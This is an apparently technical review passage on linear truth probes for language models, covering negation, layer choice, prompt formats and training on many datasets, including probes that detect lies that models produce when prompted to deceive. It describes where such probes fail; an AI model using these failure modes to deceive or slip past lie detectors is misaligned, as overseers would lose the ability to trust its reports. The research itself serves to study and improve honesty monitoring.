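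With equal numbers of all four kinds of statement, the fit reduces to averages. Let $t_A$ be the average activation of true affirmative statements minus that of false affirmative ones, and let $t_N$ be the same difference for negated statements. Under the model, $t_A = 2(t_G+t_P)$ and $t_N = 2(t_G-t_P)$, which gives

$$t_G = \frac{t_A+t_N}{4}, \qquad t_P = \frac{t_A-t_N}{4}$$

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) computes both directions this way, up to scale, for the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, using data in which every fact is written in all four forms. On balanced data, $t_G$ has the same direction as a mass-mean probe trained on affirmative and negated statements together. The least-squares fit becomes useful when the data is unbalanced, because it can still separate the two directions, whereas simple pooling mixes them.

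What $t_P$ represents is less clear. Its coefficient $\tau p$ is $+1$ for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and $-1$ for the same two statements with "Italy" in place of "France". That makes $t_P$ hard to distinguish from the "close association" feature that Marks and Tegmark proposed, and the name "polarity-sensitive truth direction" may overstate its connection to truth.

### Why an affirmative probe fails on negated statements

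In the simplest case, $\mu = 0$, $t_G=(1,0)$ and $t_P=(0,1)$. A mass-mean probe trained only on affirmative statements then points along $t_G+t_P=(1,1)$, while one trained on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements points along $t_G=(1,0)$.

| Statement | Activation | Score from affirmative probe | Score from paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, affirmative | $(1,1)$ | 2 | 1 |
| False, affirmative | $(-1,-1)$ | −2 | −1 |
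| True, negated | $(1,-1)$ | 0 | 1 |
| False, negated | $(-1,1)$ | 0 | −1 |

The affirmative probe separates true and false affirmative statements perfectly, but it gives every negated statement the same score, so its AUROC on negated statements is 0.5. If $t_P$ is twice as long, at $(0,2)$, the affirmative probe points along $(1,2)$. A true negated statement at $(1,-2)$ then scores −3, and a false one at $(-1,2)$ scores 3. The probe ranks false negated statements above true ones, so its AUROC on them is 0. The paired probe still points along $(1,0)$ and classifies every statement correctly.

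In general, the affirmative probe's score gap between true and false negated statements is proportional to

$$(t_G+t_P)\cdot(t_G-t_P)=\|t_G\|^2-\|t_P\|^2$$

This holds even if $t_G$ and $t_P$ are not perpendicular. The probe transfers to negated statements when $t_G$ is longer, fails completely when they are equally long, and inverts when $t_P$ is longer. Their relative length varies by layer and model. In Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, affirmative probes ranked negated statements better than chance on all six topics that *Probing the Geometry of Truth* tested. That paper attributes Levinstein and Herrmann's failure to how the model represents truth, not to the probing method.

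The same arithmetic shows how many negated statements a training set needs. If a fraction $q$ of the training statements is negated, and each polarity has equal numbers of true and false statements, a mass-mean probe on centered data points along

$$t_G+(1-2q)\,t_P$$

At $q=0.03$, roughly the share of negated facts in Levinstein and Herrmann's mixture, the probe keeps 94% of $t_P$. If $t_P$ were twice as long as $t_G$, the probe would invert on negated statements until $q$ passed 37.5%. This is only a rough guide, because their neural networks were more flexible than a mass-mean probe, but it suggests why 550 negated statements among 16,000 affirmative ones had so little effect.

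The example also accounts for the drawback that Marks noticed. If the activations are equally noisy in every direction, a probe's performance on affirmative statements depends on the distance between true and false statements along its direction. With $t_P=(0,1)$, that distance is 2.83 for the affirmative probe and 2 for the paired one. The paired probe's distance is smaller because it ignores $t_P$, which carries information about the label on affirmative statements.

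### The TTPD classifier

Bürger and colleagues turned the two-direction model into a classifier called TTPD, for Training of Truth and Polarity Direction. It has four steps.

1. Center the training activations and estimate $t_G$ with the least-squares fit.
2. Train a logistic regression to tell affirmative statements from negated ones. Its weight vector is the polarity direction.
3. Project every activation onto $t_G$ and onto the polarity direction, which leaves two numbers per statement.
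4. Train a final logistic regression to predict truth from those two numbers.

The polarity direction in step 2 separates affirmative from negated statements, whether they are true or false. It is different from $t_P$, which the final classifier does not use.

The polarity direction is useful because "not" can shift an activation along $t_G$ whether or not the statement is true. Suppose true affirmative statements score $+1$ along $t_G$, false ones score $-1$, and negation adds 3 to every score. True negated statements then score 4 and false ones 2, so a boundary at zero would class both as true. If the polarity projection is 1 for negated statements and 0 for affirmative ones, the final step can learn to subtract three times that projection, so that a boundary at zero separates true from false for both affirmative and negated statements.

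Step 4 fits only two weights and a constant. Ordinary logistic regression on Llama-3-8B would fit 4,096 weights at once, which gives it many more ways to use small but consistent nuisance features in the training data.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes TTPD with the original regression reversed, so that it predicts the truth label from the activation. This divides out the covariance of the activations, much as logistic regression does, so results for this version may not carry over to the original.

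### New topics, new sentence forms and lies

Bürger and colleagues trained TTPD on short affirmative and negated statements about animals, cities, chemical elements, general facts, inventors and Spanish words. They tested it on topics they had left out of training. In the final conference paper, TTPD classified 94% of these factual statements correctly. They also found the two-dimensional structure in models from several families, including Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B.

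They also tested statement types missing from the training data: conjunctions ("both ... and"), disjunctions ("either ... or") and German translations. Bürger describes the transfer as reasonably good. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* ran a similar test on Llama-3.1-8B with the same collection of statements. It trained four kinds of probe on all the single statements and tested them on conjunctions and disjunctions. Every probe scored above 0.5 AUROC on every topic. On three topics, the probes did clearly better on conjunctions than on disjunctions.

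A probe can score well above 0.5 on these conjunctions by classifying only the second half of each one. Marks and Tegmark built them so that each half is true with probability $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 71%, which makes half of the conjunctions true. Such a probe gets every true conjunction right, because both halves are true. It also gets about 59% of the false ones right, because that is how often their second half is false. Its accuracy is 79%, and by symmetry the figure is the same for disjunctions. Truth probes could realistically learn this shortcut because they read the last token, which comes straight after the second half. A score on such data therefore needs to be well above 79% to show that the probe tracks the truth of the whole sentence.

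The hardest test used 52 scenarios by Pacchiardi and colleagues (2023), in which LLaMA3-8B-Instruct itself produces the lies after reading some context. The reported accuracy differs between published versions of the paper. The final paper reports 94%, which the conference slides give more precisely as 93.8 ± 1.5%. Bürger's summary of the first version of *Truth is Universal* gives 95 ± 2%, and an abstract on the conference website, which describes a classifier that learns the general truth direction, gives 82%. The final paper's figure is the one to use. Each scenario accounts for about 2 percentage points, so 95% and 93.8% differ by less than one scenario, but 82% is about six scenarios below 93.8%.

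The summary of the first version reports 79 ± 8% for logistic regression and 73 ± 12% for CCS on the same scenarios. These probes were also trained on both affirmative and negated statements, so the figures don't measure the benefit of pairing. They suggest that, with the same varied data, the method used to extract the direction can change accuracy by about 15 points. The wide ranges also mean that the results for logistic regression and CCS depended heavily on the training run, while those for TTPD were fairly stable.

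A probe that transfers to lies in short scenarios may not transfer to lies in general. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that truth directions transferred well between short conversations that ended on a lie, but poorly to longer ones. Bürger listed longer contexts as future work, along with a more reliable way to tell whether the model treats a statement as affirmative, negated or neither. TTPD needs that information to place its boundary, and many sentences in a conversation don't fit neatly into either category.

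### Is the general direction itself a mixture?

When Bürger posted the summary online, a reader asked whether $t_G$ is a basic feature that the model uses or a combination of narrower features that happen to agree on the training data. The reader worried that if it is a combination, the probe might fail on, for example, French text.

This is the negation problem again, with language in place of polarity. Let $\ell$ be $+1$ for English and $-1$ for French, and suppose that the supposedly general part of the activation is really

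$$\tau\, t_U+\tau\ell\, t_L$$

where $t_U$ separates true from false in both languages and $t_L$ does so in opposite senses. A researcher who trains only on English will find $t_G=t_U+t_L$, and nothing in the English data can reveal that it has two parts. On French text the probe inverts if $t_L$ is longer than $t_U$. Adding more English negations wouldn't help.

Bürger replied that this possibility can't be ruled out, because nobody can test every change in the data. But Bürger pointed out that $t_G$, though learned from simple statements on a few topics, all ending in a full stop, still worked on new topics, new types of statement, the lying scenarios and statements with different final punctuation. The German statements are the most relevant to the French example, since $t_G$ was learned from English text. Bürger agreed that much more testing was needed, and doubted whether "elementary"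 features exist.

A researcher could also vary several properties together, but the result depends on which combinations the data includes. Suppose the training data consists of equal numbers of affirmative English statements and negated French ones. A feature that reverses with only polarity or only language cancels, because each property takes both values equally often. A feature that reverses with each of them has the coefficient $\tau p\ell$ and does not cancel, because $p\ell$ is $+1$ in both datasets. Adding negated English and affirmative French statements removes that feature too. With ten such properties, covering every combination would take 1,024 datasets, so in practice researchers have to guess which properties the model is likely to combine with truth.

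What a speaker believes appears to be one of those properties. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, including Bürger, 2026) tested eight probes from earlier work on 8,916 human-reviewed responses from three language models, which answered in the role of characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came under the same persona prompt. In ordinary factual training data, the speaker would accept the true statements, so a probe can't learn to distinguish what is true from what the speaker believes. Von Klinski and colleagues call for training data that breaks such links, which for personas would mean including true statements that the character rejects and false ones that the character believes.

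## How far do the layer, the model and the prompt decide the result?

A probe trained only on affirmative statements can also classify negated ones correctly if it reads a suitable layer of a suitable model. Some failures that seem to result from narrow training data may therefore come from the choice of layer or model. Earlier studies had usually picked one layer per model. To test this, Poulis and colleagues trained a separate probe at every layer of four instruction-tuned models: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2b and Gemma-2-9b. Their nine sets of statements take progressively more steps to check.

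| Task | What checking it takes | Example (some shortened) |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | One fact | Boston is in the United States |
| F1 | One fact and a negation | Boston is not in Australia |
| F2 | Two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany |
| F3 | Counting over 2 cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille |
| F4 | Counting over 5 cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund |
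| F5 | Two counts over 6 cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany and 1 in Greece: ... |
| A1 | One arithmetic operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| A2 | Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| A3 | Three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 |

The false equations are wrong by at most 10, so the error is not obvious. The probes are logistic regressions on centered activations at the last token.

### Negation and the choice of layer

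In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on F0 classified other F0 statements almost perfectly from layer 8 of 32. But on the negated statements of F1, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, so they ranked almost every false statement above almost every true one. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same data classified the negated statements well.

The general truth direction $t_G$ and the polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ explain this. At layer 7, $t_P$ accounts for about 0.38 of the truth-related variance in the activations and $t_G$ for only about 0.09. Both account for about 0.33 at layer 12, and by layer 16 $t_G$ accounts for more than $t_P$, whose share is falling. This fits the earlier result that an affirmative probe's score gap on negated statements is proportional to $\|t_G\|^2-\|t_P\|^2$. If the shares of variance are proportional to squared lengths, $t_P$ is about twice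 as long as $t_G$ at layer 7, so the probe should score false negated statements above true ones. It should be close to chance on negated statements at layer 12 and transfer to them in later layers.

Bürger and colleagues analyzed layer 12. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transitional stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of truth directions. This limits how much $t_P$ matters but does not undermine the decomposition, and paired training should still work at any layer where $t_G$ is present.

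Finding a layer where training only on affirmative statements works also requires testing on some negated ones. Scores on affirmative statements can't be used to rule out layers where the direction reverses true and false for negated statements, because they are already near perfect there. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* ran its negation test on Qwen2.5-1.5B at layer 14 of 28, the best layer on affirmative data. At that layer, the affirmative direction scored 0.981 on affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, while $t_G$ scored 0.954 on the negated ones.

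No single layer suits every kind of statement either. *How Context Shapes Truth* finds that accuracy peaks in the middle layers of all its models, but the exact layer varies. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, found the peak near layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B and near layer 21 in Gemma-2-9B. When they tested the Llama probes on statements containing "and" or "or", the peak moved to layer 16. Poulis and colleagues found that probes for F0 to F3 did well from the early or middle layers, while probes for arithmetic and longer counts needed later ones. A study that tests only one layer can therefore wrongly conclude that two kinds of statement share no truth direction, when the direction just emerges at a later layer for one of them.

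### Stronger models and further training

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* attributes probes' failure on negated statements to the model. It trains probes on affirmative statements about each of six topics and tests them on the negated versions, using eight Llama models.

| Model | Topics with AUROC above 0.5 on negated statements |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
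| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

The trend is clear, but a probe can score above 0.5 and still be useless in practice. The study also probes only one layer per model, roughly a third to two fifths of the way through. For Llama-3.1-8B this is layer 12 or 13, close to where $t_P$ and $t_G$ are equally strong, so probing a slightly deeper layer might have avoided some of the failures. $t_G$ may simply become dominant at an earlier layer in stronger models.

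Layer choice cannot explain every case, though. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes trained on affirmative statements mostly did worse than chance on negated ones, even in late layers. This supports the view that some models never represent truth the same way in affirmative and negated statements.

Further training can change this within a single model. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared base models with the same models after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example dialogues. Laubrock asked each model whether a statement about a city was true or false, and read the activations at the end of the prompt, two thirds of the way through the network. The results on negated statements, converted to AUROC, were as follows.

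| Model | Affirmative probe, base | Affirmative probe, fine-tuned | Model's own answers, base | Model's own answers, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.27 | 1.00 |

Probes trained on negated statements scored 1.00 at both stages, so the base models' activations already encoded whether those statements were true, but along a different direction from the one that worked for affirmative statements. Fine-tuning almost completely aligned the two directions in Apertus but only partly aligned them in OLMo 2.

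The fine-tuning data may explain why. Laubrock found 2,685 requests to judge statements true or false among the roughly 939,000 conversations used to fine-tune OLMo 2. No experiment tested whether the improvement disappears without these requests, so the evidence is only suggestive. If this explanation is right, varied data did help, but by changing the model instead of the probe. However, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found that post-training reduced probe transfer between ordinary truth and sycophantic lying.

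### Are simple probes enough?

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* also argues that simple supervised probes suffice when the model represents truth consistently. It compares logistic regression, mass-mean probes, support vector machines (which look for the boundary with the widest margin) and small neural networks. From Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards, they performed almost equally well on negated statements. On animal statements, the probes scored 1.0 on the trained Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.50 to 0.58 on a copy with random weights, so they did not create the signal themselves.

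The study leaves out TTPD, the classifier of Bürger and colleagues, for two reasons. Affirmative and general truth directions seem to converge in stronger models, which would make it unnecessary to treat polarity separately. TTPD's outputs also resembled those of the mass-mean probe on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about a passage. But TTPD clearly beat logistic regression on Bürger and colleagues' lying scenarios, so simple probes may be enough for negation in a strong model but not for larger changes.

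### What the model knows

A probe cannot recover a fact that the model lacks, and *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* proposes that truth occupies more dimensions when a model knows less. It takes pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", subtracts one activation from the other, and finds the direction along which these differences are largest. It then compares this single axis with a logistic-regression probe. The results for Qwen2.5-1.5B include CounterFact, a set of often obscure facts, only 32% of which the model completed correctly.

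| Data | Pairs | Single axis | Logistic regression | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common facts | 45 | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| CounterFact | 250 | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| CounterFact and TruthfulQA | 250 | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

The evidence that the gap depends on knowledge is weak. The gap grows by only 0.011 between common facts and CounterFact, which is less than the sampling error of about 0.022 that the paper gives for a single AUROC on 250 pairs. The paper also tests 14 models with up to about 3 billion parameters and concludes that the gap shrinks with knowledge within each model family. Its figures for Llama fit this conclusion, since the gap falls from 0.141 to 0.118 as the share of known facts rises from 36% to 42%. Its figures for Granite and Gemma don't. In Granite, the gap rises from 0.144 to 0.150 as the share goes from 26% to 34%. In Gemma, the instruction-tuned model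 has a slightly lower share of known facts than the base model, but its gap is 0.007 instead of 0.098.

The much larger gap on mixed data is more informative, but it does not show that truth needs several dimensions, because a logistic-regression probe also projects each activation onto one direction. That probe scored 0.841 on the mixture, almost as much as on CounterFact alone. The method that failed took the largest difference between true and false statements as the truth direction. The logistic-regression result is mildly encouraging for supervised training on mixed data, although the test pairs came from the same two datasets as the training pairs.

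Gaps in the model's knowledge still limit any probe. The paper found a truth direction with an AUROC above 0.6 for only 13 of 33 kinds of fact in OLMo-2-1B, compared with 27 in Gemma-2-2b. Training the probe on more datasets about other subjects would not give OLMo-2-1B a fact it lacks, such as who made a particular car.

### Statements that need computation

No choice of layer fixes the probes' poor performance on counting. In the experiments of Poulis and colleagues, probes trained on F0 transferred well to negations and conjunctions but poorly to counting. Training on a harder task helped little, as a probe trained on F3 scored only about 0.6 on F4. Even a probe trained on F4 reached only about 0.8. More suitable training data therefore recovers part of the loss, but much of the truth signal is either missing at the last token or not linearly readable there.

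The drop appears as soon as the list grows from two cities to three. With two cities, the model can check whether both are in the country, as it would for a conjunction, so it may not need to count. Similarly, a probe trained on arithmetic with two operations scored about 0.65 on arithmetic with three. At layer 25, the probe's direction captured 17% of the variance in the activations for F0, but only about 1% for F4. The difficulty with longer counts appeared in all four models.

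These experiments do not show whether the models failed to compute the answer or computed it in a form that the probe could not detect. Comparing the probes with the models' own answers would help, but Poulis and colleagues leave that to future work. The largest model they tested has about 9 billion parameters, and the limit might be different for a stronger model.

When Long and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge whether statements were true, it was right 93% of the time for statements with "and" but only 53% for statements with "or". The 70B version reached 90% on "or" statements. The smaller model's difficulty with "or" may explain why probes on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B did worse on "or" statements than on "and" statements for several topics. If the model has not computed whether an "or" statement is true, training the probe better will help little.

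### Asking the model to judge

Researchers usually give the model a bare statement and read the last token. Poulis and colleagues compared this with a prompt made up of "Is the following correct?", the statement and "Answer:". The probe directions learned from the two formats had low cosine similarity, whereas those learned from different wordings of the question were similar. Probes trained on bare statements also lost accuracy on the question format at many layers, although those for F0 and F1 recovered after a few layers.

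The question could also improve transfer between tasks. Llama-3.1-8B probes trained only on arithmetic transferred poorly to facts on bare statements, but almost perfectly to F0, F1 and F2 when the question was included. They still failed on F3 to F5. In the Gemma models, the question helped mainly when probes trained on counting were tested on simple facts, so the effect of an instruction depends on the model.

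Extra words alone did not produce this benefit. With two control prompts of the same length, one meaningless and one asking the model to read the sentence, probes transferred about as well as they did with bare statements. When the prompt kept the question but dropped "Answer", the directions were close to those from bare statements. The benefit seems to require both a request for a judgment and a cue to give it.

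One possible reason is that the probe then detects the answer the model is about to give, which would have the same form for arithmetic and geography. Such a probe could fail when the model lies. Long and colleagues found that probes could predict a model's instructed answer even when it was prompted to deceive, but this doesn't show whether a probe tracks the answer or the truth. They trained a separate probe for each instruction, and predicting a lie about a true-or-false statement is the same task as predicting the truth with the labels swapped. A better test would be to train a probe under honest instructions and apply it unchanged under deceptive ones.

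Worked examples in the prompt can help too. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* applies probes trained on simple statements to MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and to TriviaQA. Accuracy generally rose when the prompt included worked examples, and on MMLU it barely changed when three of the five examples had wrong solutions. The statement-trained probes generally had a higher AUROC on MMLU than probes trained on MMLU itself.

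In a practical test, the study used a probe to filter TriviaQA answers from Llama-3.1-8B. About 55% of the answers were correct overall, compared with 64% of those the probe accepted. The probe rejected a fifth of the answers, and about four in five of these were wrong. However, it caught only a little over a third of the wrong answers.

Small formatting details can distort these comparisons. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* ends each statement with a full stop so that the last token is the same in the true and false versions. Without the full stop, the last token is part of the answer, and the average gap between the single axis and the full probe fell from 0.094 to 0.016. The paper attributes this drop to the identity of the answer word, which the probe could then detect directly.

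### Which failures remain?

A better layer or a stronger model can fix some failures without new training data for the probe, most clearly failures on negation. In some Llama models, changing the prompt can also fix poor transfer from arithmetic to simple facts. Failures on unknown facts and long counts reflect limits of the model, or at least of what a linear probe can read from it, so a wider mixture of datasets is unlikely to fix them. Researchers could, however, address a mismatch between training and deployment prompts by including several formats in the training data. The similarity between differently worded questions suggests that a few formats might be enough.

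None of this readily explains why a probe trained on TruthfulQA failed on SciQ, even though the model judged most SciQ answers correctly when asked. Varied training data could help most with failures of this kind.

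## What did training on about forty datasets achieve, and how many were needed?

Training on many datasets largely fixed the failure on SciQ. When Liu and colleagues expanded the training data from TruthfulQA alone to 41 datasets, none of them SciQ, the accuracy of their mass-mean probe on SciQ rose from 49.80% to 82.60%, making it about as accurate as asking the model. Across all eight test datasets, average accuracy rose from 50.71% to 70.47% for mass-mean probes and from 54.44% to 69.24% for logistic regression. They took this as support for a universal truthfulness hyperplane, one that works on any task.

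TruthfulQA may be an unusually poor training set, because many of its false answers are popular misconceptions. We therefore can't determine from this comparison alone how much of the gain comes from variety and how much from no longer relying on TruthfulQA.

### The datasets and their wrong answers

The whole collection has 49 datasets in 17 tasks. Liu and colleagues used 14 tasks, with 41 datasets, for training and the other three, with eight datasets, for testing: short-answer question answering without a reference text, summarization and sentence completion. The paper names only 35 training datasets. The total of 41 seems to count the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of science exam questions, as two datasets, and the six subjects in Azaria and Mitchell's true/false statements as six.

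The training tasks include judging whether a film review is positive, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, identifying what a pronoun refers to, doing arithmetic, and describing a data table in words. Most items consist of a question or instruction followed by an answer, and the label records whether the answer is right. A hostile film review followed by "Negative" therefore counts as true. This notion of truth is much broader than the one in Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities.

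Every dataset also needed wrong answers, and these came from several sources.

| Source of wrong answers | Training datasets | Test datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, wrong options or false statements already in the dataset | Most of them, including TruthfulQA | SciQ, Story Cloze, HellaSwag, CoPA |
| Random changes to the data that a text describes | E2ENLG | None |
| GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 | WebNLG, SQuAD, HotpotQA, long-answer versions of Natural Questions and TriviaQA | Natural Questions, TriviaQA, XSum, CNN/Daily Mail |

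For Natural Questions, for example, GPT-4 received each question with its correct answer and wrote a plausible false answer. For XSum and CNN/Daily Mail, two collections of news articles with summaries, it received each article with its correct summary and wrote a summary containing an error.

Each dataset supplied up to 800 training items, 100 validation items and up to 5,000 test items.

### Choosing what the probe reads

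Many truth probes take the activation of a whole layer as input, but Liu and colleagues used the outputs of individual attention heads, the components of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. LLaMA2-7b-chat has 1,024 heads (32 in each of 32 layers), and each head outputs 128 numbers at the last token. They selected heads in four steps.

1. Train a preliminary probe on each head separately, using the pooled training data.
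2. Measure the accuracy of each preliminary probe on the validation items of each training dataset.
3. For each dataset, keep the head or heads with the highest accuracy.
4. Join the outputs of all the heads they kept into one long vector, and train the final probe on it.

Keeping one or two heads per dataset usually worked best, and keeping more slightly reduced accuracy. With one head for each of 41 datasets, the final vector has at most 5,248 numbers, and fewer if several datasets share a head. The researchers also tried using only the 64 numbers with the largest weights from each head, after a preliminary test in which dropping nearly half of each head's numbers did not reduce accuracy. They tuned these settings on held-out items from the training tasks, not on the test tasks.

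Probes trained on the heads scored at least 3 points higher than probes trained on whole-layer activations, whether they used 4, 8 or 12 training datasets. Probes trained on a single layer might therefore score lower with the same training data.

### Results on the three unseen tasks

The table gives accuracy on LLaMA2-7b-chat in the cross-task test. "Answer probability" means classifying an answer as true if the model gives it a probability above a threshold set on a dataset from a different task. The probes and the fine-tuned model learned from the same 41 datasets.

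| Test dataset | Asking the model | Answer probability | Logistic regression | Mass-mean | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 56.80% | 57.56% | 63.90% | 58.52% | 69.92% |
| TriviaQA | 69.90% | 68.96% | 71.36% | 71.88% | 73.34% |
| SciQ | 81.70% | 68.05% | 76.90% | 82.60% | 80.00% |
| XSum | 67.00% | 52.12% | 63.98% | 75.82% | 78.66% |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 65.98% | 61.94% | 80.66% | 71.38% | 85.68% |
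| Story Cloze | 65.71% | 56.95% | 70.71% | 73.06% | 72.07% |
| HellaSwag | 56.48% | 49.30% | 64.40% | 59.50% | 73.68% |
| CoPA | 54.50% | 72.50% | 62.00% | 71.00% | 88.00% |
| Average | 64.76% | 60.92% | 69.24% | 70.47% | 77.67% |

The mass-mean probe beat both asking the model directly and answer probability on seven of the eight datasets. Its larger gains were on summarization and sentence completion. On the three question-answering datasets, it beat the better of the two methods by less than 2 points, so it offered little advantage over asking the model directly for a user who wants to check short factual answers.

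The averages over eight datasets also depend on the smallest datasets, whose scores are noisier. Scores on CoPA, which tests how well a method picks out causes and effects, are all multiples of half a point, which suggests about 200 test items and a standard error of around 3 points. Without CoPA, the mass-mean probe's average lead over asking the model would fall from 5.7 to 4.2 points.

An accuracy of 70% is far too low for a probe that has to catch rare errors. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them false, and a probe is right 70% of the time on both true and false answers. The probe flags 70 of the false answers and 270 of the true ones, so only about one in five flagged answers is actually false.

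Some of the probes' errors might come only from a misplaced decision boundary, especially since the probe's formula has no constant term to shift it. Liu and colleagues report accuracy but not AUROC, so we can't tell from their results how many errors have this cause.

### What training on closer datasets added

Liu and colleagues also ran the cross-domain test and the in-domain test, which used all 49 datasets for training.

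| Method | Cross-task | Cross-domain | In-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 64.76% | 66.08% | 68.66% |
| Answer probability | 60.92% | 62.57% | 67.53% |
| Logistic regression | 69.24% | 71.36% | 79.06% |
| Mass-mean | 70.47% | 69.50% | 71.64% |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.67% | 76.11% | 85.19% |

The first two methods improve because their worked examples or thresholds also come from closer datasets.

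Logistic regression scored almost 10 points higher on the in-domain test than on the cross-task test, so training on the 41 datasets did not give it the best boundary for the test tasks. The mass-mean probe scored only about 1 point higher. One likely reason is that its direction is an average over all the training data, and any one dataset contributes only about a forty-ninth of that average, while logistic regression can use some of its many weights to fit a single dataset. The mass-mean probe's smaller gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it is closer to a universal boundary.

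More than half of the logistic-regression gap comes from the two summarization datasets. In-domain training raised the probe's accuracy from 63.98% to 90.20% on XSum and from 80.66% to 95.88% on CNN/Daily Mail. The fine-tuned model reached 99.38% on CNN/Daily Mail. These scores look too high for a 7-billion-parameter model whose own answers are correct about two thirds of the time. GPT-4 wrote the false summaries, while the true ones came with the datasets, so the probe and the fine-tuned model probably learned to recognize GPT-4's writing. If so, the in-domain score overstates how well a truth probe could do, and the gap overstates how much information about truth the cross-task probe missed. On the other six datasets, the gap averages about 6 points.

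Adding a closely related dataset can even lower accuracy. When Liu and colleagues added CNN/Daily Mail to the training data and tested on XSum, the fine-tuned model's accuracy fell from 78.66% to 58.20% and the mass-mean probe's from 75.82% to 67.66%. By contrast, adding XSum raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy on CNN/Daily Mail by about 10 points. A cue such as length or style that works differently in the two datasets could explain this, but they did not test it.

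### More tasks or more examples?

Liu and colleagues tested how much variety matters by gradually increasing the number of training tasks to all 14. Average cross-task accuracy generally rose as they added tasks. They do not name a number at which the gains stop, so the experiment supports using more tasks but does not establish forty datasets, or any other number, as a minimum.

The extra examples that come with each added task are unlikely to have caused the improvement. In a separate experiment, the researchers kept the training datasets the same and varied the number of examples taken from each. Ten examples per dataset (410 in total) worked about as well as 800 (at most 32,800 in total). The probe trained on TruthfulQA alone had up to 800 examples, nearly twice as many as the 410, but averaged 54% or less on the other datasets.

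The earlier worked example, with a nuisance gap of +2 or −2 at random in each dataset, can put numbers on this difference between tasks and examples. Suppose also that individual items vary around their class average with a standard deviation of 1. If a mass-mean probe learns from $k$ datasets with $n$ examples each, half of them true, the typical size of its nuisance weight is

$$\sqrt{\frac{4}{k}+\frac{4}{kn}}$$

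The term $4/k$ comes from differences between datasets, and $4/(kn)$ comes from having a limited sample of each.

| Datasets ($k$) | Examples from each ($n$) | Total examples | Typical nuisance weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 410 | 410 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 41 | 410 | 0.64 |
| 41 | 10 | 410 | 0.33 |
| 41 | 800 | 32,800 | 0.31 |

Using 80 times as many examples hardly changes the result, but spreading the same 410 examples over 41 datasets instead of one cuts the nuisance weight to a sixth. The real problem is harder, because activations have many coordinates and the datasets' nuisances are surely not independent. Liu and colleagues suggest that a linear probe needs little data.

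The method needs more than 410 labelled examples, however. Choosing the heads takes 100 validation items from each training dataset, or 4,100 in all, and the researchers used further labelled items to tune the settings. If they kept these steps in the ten-example experiment, they used most of the labels to choose heads. Adding tasks could also have helped by improving the choice of heads rather than the weights of the final probe. Varying the number of tasks while keeping the heads fixed would separate the two effects.

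*No Answer Needed* (2025) found a similar limit on the value of extra examples with a different kind of probe. It used difference-in-means probes to predict, from the question alone, whether a model would answer correctly. Probes trained on TriviaQA needed few examples and transferred to most other datasets better than the baselines did. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, they stayed near chance however many TriviaQA examples were added. The experiment doesn't show whether adding a few mathematics datasets would have been enough to fix this.

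### Does any kind of variety help?

Later experiments suggest that training on a new topic helps less than training on a new task. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained probes to detect deception, using Azaria and Mitchell's factual statements and 11 synthetic sets of other kinds of facts. It tested them on ten datasets of the model's own deceptive and honest responses. The subject and structure of the training facts, such as simple statements or "if-else" constructions, explained only 2.5% of the variation in the probes' performance. After that, the study used only the Azaria and Mitchell data. The analysis compared different factual training sets and did not measure the effect of pooling more of them, but it suggests that a dozen sets of facts may offer little more variety than one when the probes are tested on a very different task.

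More varied training data can also fail to help, even when it looks better suited to the test. *Did you lie?* (2026) compared two versions of a lie-detection probe across 31 models. One version learned from factual statements paired with prompts that encouraged honesty or deception, and the other from more varied contrasts between honest and deceptive behavior. The researchers expected the varied data to improve performance on lies with a broad range of motives, but median balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on lies and on honest answers, fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Accuracy rose for some models and fell clearly for others, such as Qwen 3.5 27B, where it dropped from 0.95 to 0.82.

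This result is a reason not to assume that variety automatically helps, but the experiment did not directly replicate the forty-dataset one. Its target was lying rather than the truth of supplied answers. It also replaced one training set with another instead of adding datasets one by one, so the quality of the new data might matter as much as its variety.

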